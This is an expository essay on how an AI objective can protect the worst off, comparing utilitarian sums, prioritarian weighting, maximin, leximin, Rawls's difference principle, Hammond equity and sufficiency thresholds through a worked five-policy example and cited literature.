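# Sufficiency thresholds, maximin and leximin as protections for the worst off in an AI objective

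## The problem and a worked example

An AI system whose decisions affect many people needs an objective, which is a criterion for ranking the outcomes it can bring about. A common proposal is to score how well each person fares, add up the scores, and choose the outcome with the largest total. But an outcome with a large total can still leave someone faring terribly. Two families of rules aim to prevent this. Threshold rules, which philosophers call sufficientarian, give priority to people below a line that marks "enough". Maximin and leximin give priority to whoever is worst off, however well or badly that person fares.

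Both families grew out of arguments about human societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of society they would turn out to be. Part of his answer was the difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls was writing against utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) repeats a frequent criticism of that view, that it overlooks the distinctness of individuals. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that equality has no moral importance in itself and that what matters is whether each person has enough. He held that once everyone does, it is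 no moral concern that some have more.

### Welfare functions as goals for AI systems

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) asks whose goals an AI system should serve. It calls a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, even at other people's expense, and socially aligned when its goals include the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model does what its operator wants but harms people who never agreed to bear that harm, which economists call an externality.

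Korinek and Balwit define "the goals of society" using the social welfare function from welfare economics, a formula that scores each available choice by how desirable it is for society. The utilitarian (or Benthamite) version adds up everyone's utility with equal weight, and the Rawlsian (or maximin) version uses only the utility of the worst-off member. The approach appeals to AI developers because they already train systems to maximise a number. Korinek and Balwit warn that welfare functions usually measure only consequences for individuals, so they can omit duties that society also cares about. The functions also require a complete social ranking of all choices, which a divided society may not have. In a footnote, they add that no utility function can capture lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration always comes first and the next counts only when the first is tied. Leximin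 has this form, so over a continuous range of welfare levels there is no single number that a leximin system could maximise.

The sum has a theorem behind it. John Harsanyi proved in 1955, in the version that *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives, that if individuals and society both rank risky prospects by the axioms of expected utility, if society treats people symmetrically, and if society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the social ranking must follow the sum of individual utilities. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, accordingly describe average utility as a natural goal for training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. (For a fixed population, the average and the sum rank outcomes identically.)

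Training of this kind often misses the average it aims at. A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but may show little about how strongly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) adds that pooling everyone's choices into one reward model lets majority preferences dominate. Better measurement would bring the trained system closer to the true average, but it would not help a person who is left badly off when that average is maximised. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which half the users get utility 1 from the first of two answers and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed way of mixing the two answers then has an average of 1/2, so always giving the first answer scores as well as a coin toss, even though it leaves half the users with nothing. If the first group is even slightly larger,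 always giving its preferred answer is the only choice that maximises the average. Brodkey and colleagues respond by serving different groups differently, which works for chatbot answers but cannot work where everyone has to live with the same outcome.

### Five policies for four people

The table below describes such a shared outcome. An AI system must choose one of five policies, and each policy gives four people the welfare levels in its row. A welfare level of 10 counts as enough.

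| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 40 | 90 | 141 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 25 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 9 | 20 | 43 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 43 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 34 |

The sum picks A, by a factor of two over the runner-up, and person 1 ends up at 2.

A utilitarian can fairly reply that maximising total welfare often means moving money to the poor, because an extra thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But the numbers in the table already include this effect, since they measure welfare, not money. The problem arises when each unit of resources would improve a person's welfare only a little, because a system that maximises the sum will use those resources elsewhere. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, mentions patients with rare and incurable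 diseases, whom standard cost-effectiveness analysis neglects.

There is some evidence that language models drift the same way without being told to. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks to twelve recipients of unequal ability. They measured efficiency as successes per unit of cost, and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, so that 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks. The models' fairness scores ran from 0.415 to 0.637, while random assignment scored 0.817. Shi and colleagues read this as a utilitarian default, but the models fell well short of maximising efficiency: none scored above 70, while a simple rule that favoured the best performers scored 122. Because the recipients were themselves smaller language models and "welfare" meant the number of tasks received, the result is weak evidence of how today's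 systems would treat people.

### Compromise among the powerful

Bargaining can also lead to policy A, if nobody agrees on a formula and the parties who control the system negotiate over what it should do. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies a machine with several owners and looks for policies that are Pareto optimal among them, meaning that no owner can do better without another doing worse. If persons 3 and 4 are the only owners, the interests of persons 1 and 2 get no weight. Persons 3 and 4 each fare better under A than under any other policy, so they agree on A however their two interests are weighted.

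Giving every party a say in an AI system's objective does not guarantee that the worst off are protected. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers individuals, companies or states as joint principals of one AI system. It shows that when the principals hold different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal system gives more priority over time to those whose beliefs better predicted what it observed, so a party with poor forecasts loses influence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that bargains also depend heavily on the distribution of power and on what happens if the talks fail. Somebody who would be at 1 without a deal has reason to accept 2. Even the "egalitarian" bargaining rule takes unequal no-deal positions as given, since it maximises the smallest gain that any party makes over its no-deal position, as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes it.

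Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a possible deal between the United States and China. Without a deal, each has an even chance of either seizing 10,000 units of future resources or falling back to 1. If the value of resources grows with their logarithm, that gamble is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources gives each of them 5,000. The essay's basic case for such deals is that every party improves its prospects "and nobody else is hurt". The arithmetic shows that both parties gain, but it leaves out third countries, so it cannot show that nobody else is hurt. However, the alternative in this scenario is that one power takes nearly everything, which could easily be worse for bystanders too. Growiec and Prettner (2026) raise a related worry in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect the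 choice to deploy transformative AI to fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to gamble with everyone's survival.

### What the numbers have to mean

Every rule in this field starts from a list of welfare levels, one for each person, written $(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n)$. The list is useful only if the numbers are comparable between people. We can compare levels, as in "person 1 fares worse than person 2", or gains, as in "four more points for person 1 is a bigger improvement than three more for person 2".

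Ranking policies by their sum requires only comparisons of people's gains. If we add 100 to person 1's number in every row of the table, each total rises by 100 and policy A still wins, although person 1 now looks like the best-off of the four. If we instead multiply person 1's numbers by twenty, A totals 179 and B totals 184, so the choice changes. Maximin requires knowing who is worst off, but not how one person's gain compares with another's. A threshold also requires comparing levels, since it sorts people by whether they reach the line. It is a strong assumption that people's gains or levels can be compared, but without it aggregation runs into Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950, which Korinek and Balwit cite for the difficulty of building social preferences out of individual rankings. Arrow showed that when no comparisons between people are available, only a dictatorship satisfies his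 other conditions.

Nearly everyone accepts two principles. The strong Pareto principle, as Sakamoto states it, is that one outcome is better than another if nobody fares worse under it and somebody fares better. Anonymity is the principle that it does not matter who gets which number, so (2, 9, 40, 90) and (90, 40, 9, 2) rank equally. Neither principle protects person 1. For any two policies in the table, each is better than the other for somebody, so Pareto cannot rank them. Adding anonymity does not help, because every row already runs from the worst-off person to the best-off, and no reordering makes one row at least as good as another in every place. The two principles therefore rule out none of the five policies, and any case against A has to rest on something more.

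Prioritarianism is the mildest addition. It scores an outcome as $g(u_1) + g(u_2) + \dots + g(u_n)$, where $g$ is a function of welfare that rises more and more slowly. If $g$ is the square root, a five-point gain from 4 to 9 adds one unit to the score, as does a nineteen-point gain from 81 to 100. Policy D differs from policy C only in moving one point from person 3 to person 2. The plain sum is 43 for both, but a prioritarian ranks D higher because person 2 is worse off.

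Because the extra weight on the worst off is finite, a large enough gain for the better off can outweigh a small gain for the worst off. Moving from A to B gives person 1 four points and takes a combined 75 from persons 3 and 4. A gently curved $g$ keeps A above B, and a steeply curved one ranks B above A. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a family of welfare functions in which one parameter controls the steepness. The family runs from the plain sum (utilitarianism), through the Nash welfare function, which multiplies people's utilities together, to a limit where only the minimum counts (maximin). Somebody has to choose the setting, and Growiec and Prettner argue that whatever setting a powerful AI system ends up with will differ from what some people would have wanted. They conclude that bad outcomes for many people remain plausible even when the system's goals match human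 wellbeing in principle.

### Objective, constraint or tie-breaker

A protection for the worst off can occupy three positions in an AI objective, and the same idea has very different effects in each.

Maximin can be the whole objective. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) offers a formula in which the system values a course of events by the lowest value that any person assigns to it. The book then moves from this formula to a weighting that it likens to progressive taxation, arguing that even the most progressive societies also help citizens who are not the worst off.

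A sufficiency threshold can be a constraint, so that the system maximises something else among the policies that bring everyone up to some level. With a floor of 6, A and E fail, and B has the highest sum among the rest. With a floor of 7, only C and D pass. With a floor of 8, no policy passes, so a designer also has to specify what the system does when it can't meet the constraint. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives training targets of this type, which maximise the utilitarian sum subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group. Protection of the worst-off person is a special case. The floor can also differ from person to person. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines "uplift" as the condition that every type of person does better with the algorithm than alone.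 This rules out making anybody worse off, but a person who does badly alone may do only slightly better with the system.

Concern for the worse off can also serve as a tie-breaker, which applies only when policies score equally on the main objective. Among the policies that meet a floor of 7, C and D tie at 43, and the tie-breaker can favour D. On the full table it would never apply, because A alone has the largest sum. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) treats this weakness as an advantage for a different purpose. It cites a theorem on which, under certain conditions, anything other than people's welfare, such as the AI system's own judgement, can only decide between outcomes with equal welfare scores, and so cannot harm society. The same weakness leaves person 1 unprotected, because a tie-breaker cannot give up even one point of the total to raise them above 2.

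## Maximin, the difference principle and leximin

Maximin and leximin both begin by sorting the welfare levels under each policy from lowest to highest. Write the sorted list as $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$, so that $u_{(1)}$ is the level of whoever is worst off. Maximin compares two outcomes by this first entry alone:

$$u \text{ is at least as good as } v \iff u_{(1)} \ge v_{(1)}$$

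The lowest levels under policies A to E are 2, 6, 7, 7 and 1. Maximin therefore puts C and D joint first, followed by B, A and E.

Leximin makes the same comparison but carries on when it ends in a tie. In the definition that *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives, $u$ is better than $v$ if there is some position $k$ at which

$$u_{(k)} > v_{(k)} \quad \text{and} \quad u_{(j)} = v_{(j)} \text{ for every } j < k$$

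Two outcomes tie only if their sorted lists are identical. Policy C gives 7, 7, 9, 20 and policy D gives 7, 8, 8, 20. The first entries match and D's second entry is higher, so D ranks above C regardless of C's higher third entry. The full leximin ranking is D, C, B, A, E.

Maximin's ties are a defect because they can violate the strong Pareto principle, which requires an outcome to rank higher when somebody fares better and nobody fares worse. A policy F that gives the four people 7, 8, 9 and 20 is better than D for person 3 and worse for nobody, so the principle requires F to rank higher. Maximin ranks them equal, and would still do so if F raised persons 2, 3 and 4 to a thousand each. It satisfies only the weak Pareto principle, which requires an outcome to rank higher when everybody fares better. Leximin satisfies the strong version. If some people gain and nobody loses, every entry in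 the sorted list is at least as high as before and at least one is higher, so the first difference between the lists favours the improvement.

People whom a decision does not affect cause a similar problem for maximin. Suppose a fifth person's welfare level is 1 whatever the AI system does. The lowest level is then 1 under every policy, so maximin ranks all five policies equally, including A and E. Leximin still picks D, because adding the same entry to every list changes none of the comparisons. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* treats this independence from unaffected people as a basic requirement and notes that both leximin and the utilitarian sum meet it. This independence matters a great deal for an AI system, because most single decisions do nothing for the worst-off person in a large population.

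However, unlike maximin, leximin violates continuity, the requirement that very small changes in welfare never reverse a strict ranking. For example, if person 1's level under D falls from 7 to 6.999, leximin switches from D to C.

### Rawls's principle for institutions

Rawls's difference principle resembles maximin, but he meant it for a narrower use. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates it with entrepreneurs and unskilled labourers. People who start life in the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than those who start among the unskilled. The difference principle permits this inequality only if reducing it would leave the unskilled even worse off. That could be true if the hope of large rewards leads entrepreneurs to innovate and production becomes more efficient, which then improves workers' prospects. Rawls argues that a defender of the inequality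 has to make some argument of this kind, but he does not claim that incentives work this way.

The principle judges what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions. It judges them by the expectations of representative members of social groups, and it measures those expectations in primary goods, which are things that people want whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. (He later adds a sense of one's own worth.)

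The difference principle also ranks below fair equality of opportunity, which in turn ranks below equal basic liberties. Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls's Principles* explains that a society may not give up liberties for economic gains, or compromise equal opportunity to raise the living standards of the worst-off class. Rawls's final statement of the difference principle, which Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces, adds that benefits to the least advantaged must be consistent with a principle of just savings for later generations.

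Rawls avoided the name "maximin" in the book because economists already used it for a rule of choice under great uncertainty, which tells a person to pick the option whose worst possible result is best. He did not want readers to think that his principle rested on extreme aversion to risk. Shenoy and Martin list several later places where he does call the difference principle a maximin principle. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, uses the term throughout but insists that the criterion of fair distribution and the rule for uncertainty are "two very different things". He and Harsanyi disagreed about whether the first depends on the second in their dispute over the veil of ignorance.

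### Does raising the worst off raise everyone?

Rawls expected the difference principle to disadvantage people above the lowest position less than one might fear, because he thought that expectations were often "chain-connected". This means that any advantage to the best off that raises the lowest position also raises every position in between. For example, if higher rewards for entrepreneurs help the unskilled worker, they help the semi-skilled worker too. He thought this plausible because the basic structure serves interests that everyone shares and because its offices are open to all.

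The example policies show what happens when chain connection fails. If the four people represent four classes, moving from D to E raises person 1 from 1 to 7 and person 4 from 12 to 20, but lowers person 2 from 10 to 8 and person 3 from 11 to 8. Part of the improvement at the bottom therefore comes from losses in the middle. Rawls accepts this result. He writes that when chain connection does not hold, the better off should have no veto over benefits for the least favoured.

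Rawls (1971) held in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* that, given chain connection, following the difference principle would in practice lead to the same arrangements as maximising average utility or efficiency. In the 1999 edition, he claimed only that the consequences would be "somewhat similar".

Rawls also assumed that expectations were "close-knit", so that nobody's prospects could change without changing everyone else's. Where this fails, some changes benefit others without affecting the worst off. For such cases he stated a lexical difference principle, citing Amartya Sen: maximise the welfare of the worst-off representative, then, with that level equal, the welfare of the second worst off, and so on up to the best off. This is leximin applied to representative members of groups. In the 1971 edition, Rawls sets this principle aside and uses the simpler form. In the revised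 edition, he argues that when the better off stand to gain significantly, there will surely be some way to improve the position of the less advantaged as well.

That expectation is reasonable for a whole society, which can adjust taxes, schools and wages until some of the gain reaches the worst off, but much less so for an AI system with few options. Moving from C to D does nothing for person 1, and the system has no sixth policy that would share the benefit. Anyone who applies Rawls's idea to single decisions will therefore need the lexical version far more often than he did.

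### From institutions to single decisions

Rawls resisted applying the principle to single decisions. He contrasted his subject with "allocative justice", which concerns dividing a given collection of goods among particular people who have known desires and did not produce the goods together. The choice among the five policies is close to this problem. Rawls held that the justice of a distribution depends on the system that produced it and on what people did in good faith under that system's rules. He thought it a mistake to demand that every separate change be just in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* points out that a utilitarian, by contrast, applies one principle to individual actions, constitutions and international relations.

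Turning the difference principle into a formula over welfare levels removes several of its parts, including the priority of liberty. Suppose policy D keeps person 1 at 7 by forbidding person 4 to change jobs. Rawls would reject D before comparing anyone's income, whereas under maximin the ban matters only through its effect on welfare. A designer can restore the liberties as separate constraints.

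The measure changes as well. Rawls judges how well off people are by their primary goods, not by the satisfaction they get from them, because he assumes people can adjust their aims to their situation. Two people with equal rights and incomes count as equally well off, even if one has expensive tastes and is miserable. A welfare formula gives the miserable one priority. That could well be an improvement if the misery comes from depression rather than expensive tastes. But incomes and legal rights are much easier to observe than happiness, and Rawls thought citizens could agree on them as a public standard.

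The largest change is from groups to individuals. The life prospects of unskilled workers as a group hardly change when one worker has terrible luck, but the lowest individual level can depend entirely on that worker. Rawls also assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities lie within a normal range, and he sets aside hard questions about health care. Individual maximin is most demanding in these cases, since a very sick patient may need enormous resources for a tiny improvement. Harsanyi used such cases as counterexamples to maximin.

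Objections to maximin as a welfare formula therefore do not automatically count against Rawls, and his arguments do not automatically support the formula. His arguments would apply best to an AI system that designs something like a national tax and benefit scheme, and worst to one that assigns hospital beds.

### Hammond equity

Economists have built a separate case for leximin that does not depend on Rawls's account of institutions. It starts from conflicts between two people. Take two outcomes $u$ and $v$ that differ only in how persons $i$ and $j$ fare. Hammond equity, as Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, state it, is the condition that

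$$\text{if } v_i < u_i \le u_j < v_j, \text{ then } u \text{ is at least as good as } v$$

The condition is that if person $i$ is worse off than $j$ in $v$, and moving to $u$ makes $i$ better off and $j$ worse off without $i$ overtaking $j$, then $u$ is at least as good as $v$. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces the idea to a weaker equity axiom that Sen proposed in 1973.

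Hammond equity puts no limit on how much $j$ may lose. The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle also favours moves that narrow the gap between two people, but only when the gain equals the loss. Replacing C with D is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, because person 2 gains one point and person 3 loses one. If we changed D by raising person 1 from 7 to 7.1 and lowering person 4 from 20 to 9, the Pigou–Dalton principle would not apply, but Hammond equity would still favour the change.

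*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) distinguishes Hammond equity, which ranks the outcome with the narrower gap as at least as good, from "strong equity", which ranks it as strictly better. The difference disappears if we accept strong Pareto, because we can use Hammond equity to approve a slightly smaller gain for $i$ and then strong Pareto to count the rest of the gain as a strict improvement.

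Peter Hammond proved in 1976, as Nakada and Sakamoto state the result, that a complete and consistent ranking satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity if and only if it is leximin. This is surprising because Hammond equity covers only two people at a time, while leximin gives the worst-off person priority over everyone else at once. The route from B to D shows how the two-person condition leads to this priority.

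| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Reason it is at least as good as the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B | 6 | 9 | 25 | 30 | |
| First change | 6.3 | 9 | 25 | 20 | Hammond equity, persons 1 and 4 |
| Second change | 6.6 | 9 | 8 | 20 | Hammond equity, persons 1 and 3 |
| Third change | 6.9 | 8 | 8 | 20 | Hammond equity, persons 1 and 2 |
| Policy D | 7 | 8 | 8 | 20 | Strong Pareto (strictly better) |

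Each row is at least as good as the one before and the last step is a strict improvement, so D must be better than B. Person 1 has gained one point and the other three have lost 28 between them. The method works for any number of people, because we can divide the worst-off person's gain into as many small parts as there are people who lose. Hammond (1979) generalised this pattern in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showing that, under certain background conditions, whatever standard of equity governs choices that affect only two people also governs choices that affect everyone.

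D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved a closely related theorem using the strict form of the equity axiom. They called the underlying judgement "extremist" and acknowledged Harsanyi's "cogent examples" against it. The proof is only as convincing as Hammond equity, and a reader who finds the trade from B to D unacceptable has good reason to reject that axiom. Sakamoto derives leximin by replacing Hammond equity with two other requirements. One is a strong principle of non-aggregation, which limits how far small gains to many better-off people can add up against someone worse off. The other is that copying the whole population several times over should not alter a ranking. A critic of Hammond equity may well dislike non-aggregation for the same reason, but the two arguments do not share their most controversial premise.

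### Comparing levels without comparing gains

D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin from assumptions about what the person ranking the outcomes can know. Suppose we can tell who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. Then any change to the welfare scale that keeps the levels in the same order preserves all the information we have, and should leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In the example, we could replace the levels 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90 with 12.1, 12.2, 12.3, 12.4 and 12.5. D is still the best policy under leximin, but B now has the highest sum, with 39.5 against 35.9 for A. The sum therefore depends on the sizes of the differences, which we assumed we cannot know.

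The reverse assumption is that we can compare gains between people but not their levels. We may then add a different constant to each person's scale without changing anything that matters. This never changes how the sum ranks policies, but it can change how maximin and leximin rank them. If we again add 100 to person 1's level under every policy, the lowest levels become 9, 9, 7, 8 and 10, so both rules switch from D to E, the policy that is worst for person 1.

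D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that these two assumptions can decide between the utilitarian sum and leximin. They required strong Pareto, anonymity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare in those two. If gains can be compared between people but levels cannot, only the utilitarian sum satisfies all the requirements. If levels can be compared but gains cannot, and unaffected people must have no influence on the ranking, only leximin and leximax remain. Leximax gives the best off the priority that leximin gives the worst off. Adding a minimal equity condition, which simply excludes leximax, leaves leximin.

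The choice is this stark because, without the sizes of gains and losses, all conflicts between a worse-off and a better-off person look alike. The order of levels is the same whether the worse-off person gains one point and the other loses a hundred, or the worse-off person gains a hundred and the other loses one. A rule based only on that order must therefore favor the same person in both cases, so the worse-off person either always wins or always loses.

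This makes leximin attractive when information is poor. Rawls made a similar point in favour of the difference principle. Once we have found the least advantaged group, we need only judge which arrangement is better for that group, not how much better. But this argument loses its force when we have better information. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once we compare welfare between people at all, the supposed saving in information is illusory, and it is natural to assume that both levels and gains are comparable. An AI system that assigns each person a welfare score already treats both as comparable, so we could not justify ignoring gains on the grounds that the system cannot measure them.

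They left open which rules would remain possible under that richer assumption. According to Nakada and Sakamoto, Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that anonymity, strong Pareto and the irrelevance of unaffected people then allow only leximin, leximax and rules that follow the utilitarian sum whenever the totals differ. Prioritarianism is not among them because the theorem also requires the ranking to stay the same when we add a constant to everyone's level. The prioritarian function $g(u) = -1/u$ ranks policy B above A in the example, but if everyone's level rises by 100, it ranks A above B because the curve is much closer to a straight line over the new range. Nakada and Sakamoto deny that such invariance requirements are morally significant. If they are right, the theorem gives no reason to reject prioritarianism, and the choice between leximin and a finite priority for the worse off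 must be made on other grounds.

### Leximin as a limit

Prioritarian rules approach leximin as their weights get steeper. For example, a rule can score each level $u$ as $g(u) = -1/u^p$ and add up the scores for each policy. A larger $p$ gives more weight to low levels.

| Function $g(u)$ | Ranking of the five policies |
|---|---|
| $u$ (the plain sum) | A, B, C and D tied, E |
| $\sqrt{u}$ | A, B, D, C, E |
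| $-1/u$ | B, D, C, A, E |
| $-1/u^4$ | D, B, C, A, E |
| $-1/u^5$ | D, C, B, A, E |

The last row is the leximin ranking. As $p$ rises, the term for the lowest level grows relative to the others until it outweighs all of them combined. If two policies have the same lowest level, those terms cancel and the second-lowest level decides the ranking. The rankings therefore converge on leximin, which breaks such ties, rather than on maximin, which does not.

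No single value of $p$ reproduces leximin in every case. Leximin ranks an outcome in which a million people are all at 7 above one in which a single person is at 6 and the rest are enormously well off. The prioritarian sum is guaranteed to give the same ranking only if $p$ is at least about 90. If the single person is at 6.99, $p$ must be more than 9,600.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* obtains the same limit by weighting positions instead of levels. The lowest level gets weight 1, the next $\alpha$, the next $\alpha^2$ and so on, and the ranking converges to leximin as $\alpha$ approaches 0. With $\alpha = 0.25$, B still ranks first in the example. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores are 3.39 for A, 7.18 for B, 7.81 for C, 7.90 for D and 2.12 for E, so the ranking again matches leximin.

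No scoring function can capture leximin, the limit itself, over a continuous range of levels. For two people and any level $x$, leximin ranks $(x, x+2)$ above $(x, x+1)$, so a scoring function would need a gap between their scores. Any such pair with a higher $x$ ranks above both, so the gaps for different values of $x$ cannot overlap. Each gap would then contain a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of $x$ and only countably many fractions.

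A developer who needs a number to maximise can still use a steep $g$ or a small $\alpha$. The result will differ from leximin mainly where the worst off would gain very little and others would lose a great deal, and many people would consider that an advantage. If the list of policies is finite, a system can apply leximin directly by sorting each policy's welfare levels from lowest to highest and comparing them entry by entry.

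### Finding the worst off

Neither maximin nor leximin uses the example's threshold of 10 for having enough, so each ranks the policies the same way whether enough is 5 or 50. Both also give priority to the worst off at every level of welfare. If all four people fared ten times as well under each policy, leximin would still choose D, even though the worst-off person under D would be at 70. Nakada and Sakamoto show that leximin is equivalent to a rule with so many thresholds that one lies between any two welfare levels. Under that rule, anyone even slightly worse off than another person is below a threshold that the other has passed, and so takes absolute priority.

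Even without a threshold, a designer has to find out who is worst off, which means choosing a measure and deciding whether to compare whole lives or people's situations at one moment. Mistakes matter more here than they would if the system maximized a sum of welfare. If the system overestimates person 1's level under D by 1.5, the true level is 5.5 and B was the better choice. In a large population, the lowest recorded level may belong to somebody whose welfare the system has badly underestimated, and leximin would then give priority to the wrong person.

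Rawls's use of groups reduces this danger because errors about individuals partly cancel in an average. But someone then has to define the least advantaged group, and Rawls conceded that any way of doing so involves "a certain arbitrariness".

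## Sufficiency thresholds

Unlike maximin and leximin, threshold rules stop giving people special priority once they reach the threshold. This is a deep philosophical disagreement, but the formulas differ less. Raising a single exponent turns a rule that counts how many people have enough into one that ranks the five example policies exactly as leximin does.

### What "enough" is supposed to do

Frankfurt argued that a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than he has. He may still be miserable, provided he can't reasonably blame the misery on a lack of money. A rich person with severe depression therefore has enough money by Frankfurt's standard but falls below a threshold set on a scale of welfare. The formal rules mostly use welfare, so they are based more on the structure of Frankfurt's view than on his account of what enough means.

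They also had to fill a gap in Frankfurt's account. *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* points out that he was mainly attacking egalitarianism and left his positive case incomplete. The slogan that each person should have enough does not determine what to do when some people will fall short whatever we choose.

Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) split the doctrine into two claims. The positive thesis is that it is especially important that people live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements do not apply above that threshold. Someone could accept only the positive thesis, thinking that ending deprivation is urgent but that large inequalities among comfortable people are also unfair.

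In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer (2021) distinguishes two readings of the positive thesis. One gives priority to benefits for people below the threshold, and the other gives priority to benefits that lift people over it. If the threshold is 10, raising someone from 1 to 2 has priority only on the first reading. Much of the disagreement between threshold rules comes from this ambiguity.

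On the negative thesis, it doesn't matter how welfare is spread among people who have enough, but it may still matter how much welfare they have in total. A rule that adds up welfare above the threshold and ignores who gets it is therefore consistent with the thesis, at least on a natural reading. Treating all welfare above the threshold as worthless requires a stronger claim.

Roger Crisp bases a threshold on compassion in "Equality, Priority, and Compassion" (2003). He imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off, and who therefore gives priority to the worse off "when, and only when, those worse-off are themselves badly off" (quoted in Shields 2012, *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*). A millionaire does not attract compassion merely for having less than a billionaire, so the priority stops at some level.

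Crisp was arguing against prioritarianism. Under the square-root version, one person's fall from 9 to 4 lowers the score by 1, while a one-point gain for someone at 10,000 raises it by about 0.005. It takes 201 such gains to outweigh the loss, and a system that serves millions of people could easily reach that many. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) describes Crisp's threshold as blocking this implication, because gains to people above the line can never justify losses to people below it.

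Shields keeps the positive thesis but replaces the negative one with a shift thesis. On his view, we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and once they have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change but need not disappear. The negative thesis is the special case in which the change leaves no distributive concern.

Suppose that enough is 6 in the example, so that everyone has enough under B, C and D. Somebody who accepts the negative thesis may pick B, because it has the largest total. The shift thesis also permits a strong concern for the worst off above the line, which would favour D. Timmer notes that a threshold view can be combined with almost any principle within each range, including maximin and the utilitarian sum.

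Timmer counts a view as sufficientarian if it gives lower levels of a good priority over higher levels of the same good, for reasons that do not derive from another goal such as equality. This definition excludes Rawls's theory, whose strict priorities hold between different goods, such as liberties and income. It also excludes prioritarian views that use a poverty line only as a convenient way to direct help.

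### Counting people and measuring shortfalls

Person $i$ has enough if $u_i \ge \theta$, where $\theta$ is the threshold. The simplest ranking sorts outcomes into two grades, those in which everyone has enough and all the others. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* starts from this two-grade ranking and treats it as the common core of threshold views. But at a threshold of 10, none of the five policies gives everyone enough, so all five tie.

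The headcount rule breaks many of these ties by maximising the number of people who have enough:

$$n(u) = \text{the number of people } i \text{ with } u_i \ge \theta$$

Policy E brings three people up to 10, A and B bring two, and C and D bring one. The headcount rule therefore selects E, which leaves person 1 at 1. Some philosophers accept such results. Timmer quotes Dale Dorsey, who holds that an outcome is better if more people reach the basic minimum, no matter how well off people are above or below it. Many other sufficientarians reject the headcount as a guide to policy.

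Shortfall rules look at how far below the line people are. In the version used here, the rule minimises

$$S_p(u) = \sum_{i:\,u_i < \theta} (\theta - u_i)^p$$

where the exponent $p$ is a positive number that fixes how much a deep shortfall counts compared with a shallow one. When $p = 1$, the rule adds up the shortfalls. As $p$ approaches 0, every shortfall counts as 1 regardless of its size, so the total becomes the number of people who lack enough, and the ranking becomes the headcount ranking. Economists use the same family to measure poverty, with the poverty line as the threshold.

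| Exponent | A | B | C | D | E | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (headcount) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | E |
| 1/2 | 3.83 | 3 | 4.46 | 4.56 | 3 | B and E |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | B |
| 2 | 65 | 17 | 19 | 17 | 81 | B and D |
| 3 | 513 | 65 | 55 | 43 | 729 | D |

E is best for exponents below 1/2, B for exponents between 1/2 and 2, and D for exponents above 2. A designer who says only that the system will minimise shortfalls from 10 leaves open which of these three very different options it will choose.

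The exponent controls who gets help first. With $p = 2$, raising somebody from 1 to 2 removes 17 from the total, while raising somebody from 9 to 10 removes only 1. With $p = 1/2$, the same two improvements remove about 0.17 and 1, so the rule favours the person closer to the line. An exponent below 1 therefore behaves much like the headcount, although it responds to every gain below the line.

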